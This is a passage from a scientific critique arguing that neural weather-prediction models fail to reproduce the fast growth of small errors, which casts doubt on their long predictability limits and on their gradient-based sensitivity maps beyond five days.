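These models are most clearly unfit for studying how far ahead anyone could ever forecast. That limit depends on the growth of tiny errors, which the models either lack or imitate with rounding noise. Selz and Craig therefore consider conventional models more reliable on this topic. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), as its title indicates, puts the limit much later than the usual estimate of about two weeks. A long limit from a neural model would be more convincing if that model had first reproduced the fast error growth that shortens it.

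The same doubt applies to Baño-Medina and colleagues' proposal to calculate sensitivities more than five days ahead. They argue that backpropagation, unlike an adjoint, does not assume that disturbances grow linearly. But a gradient describes the response to very small changes no matter how it is calculated, and these models handle very small changes worst. A physics-based adjoint becomes unreliable after a few days partly because small changes soon grow too large for a linear calculation. A neural model's sensitivity maps might stay smooth for longer only because the model fails to reproduce that growth, and the agreement on Xynthia at 36 hours cannot rule this out.
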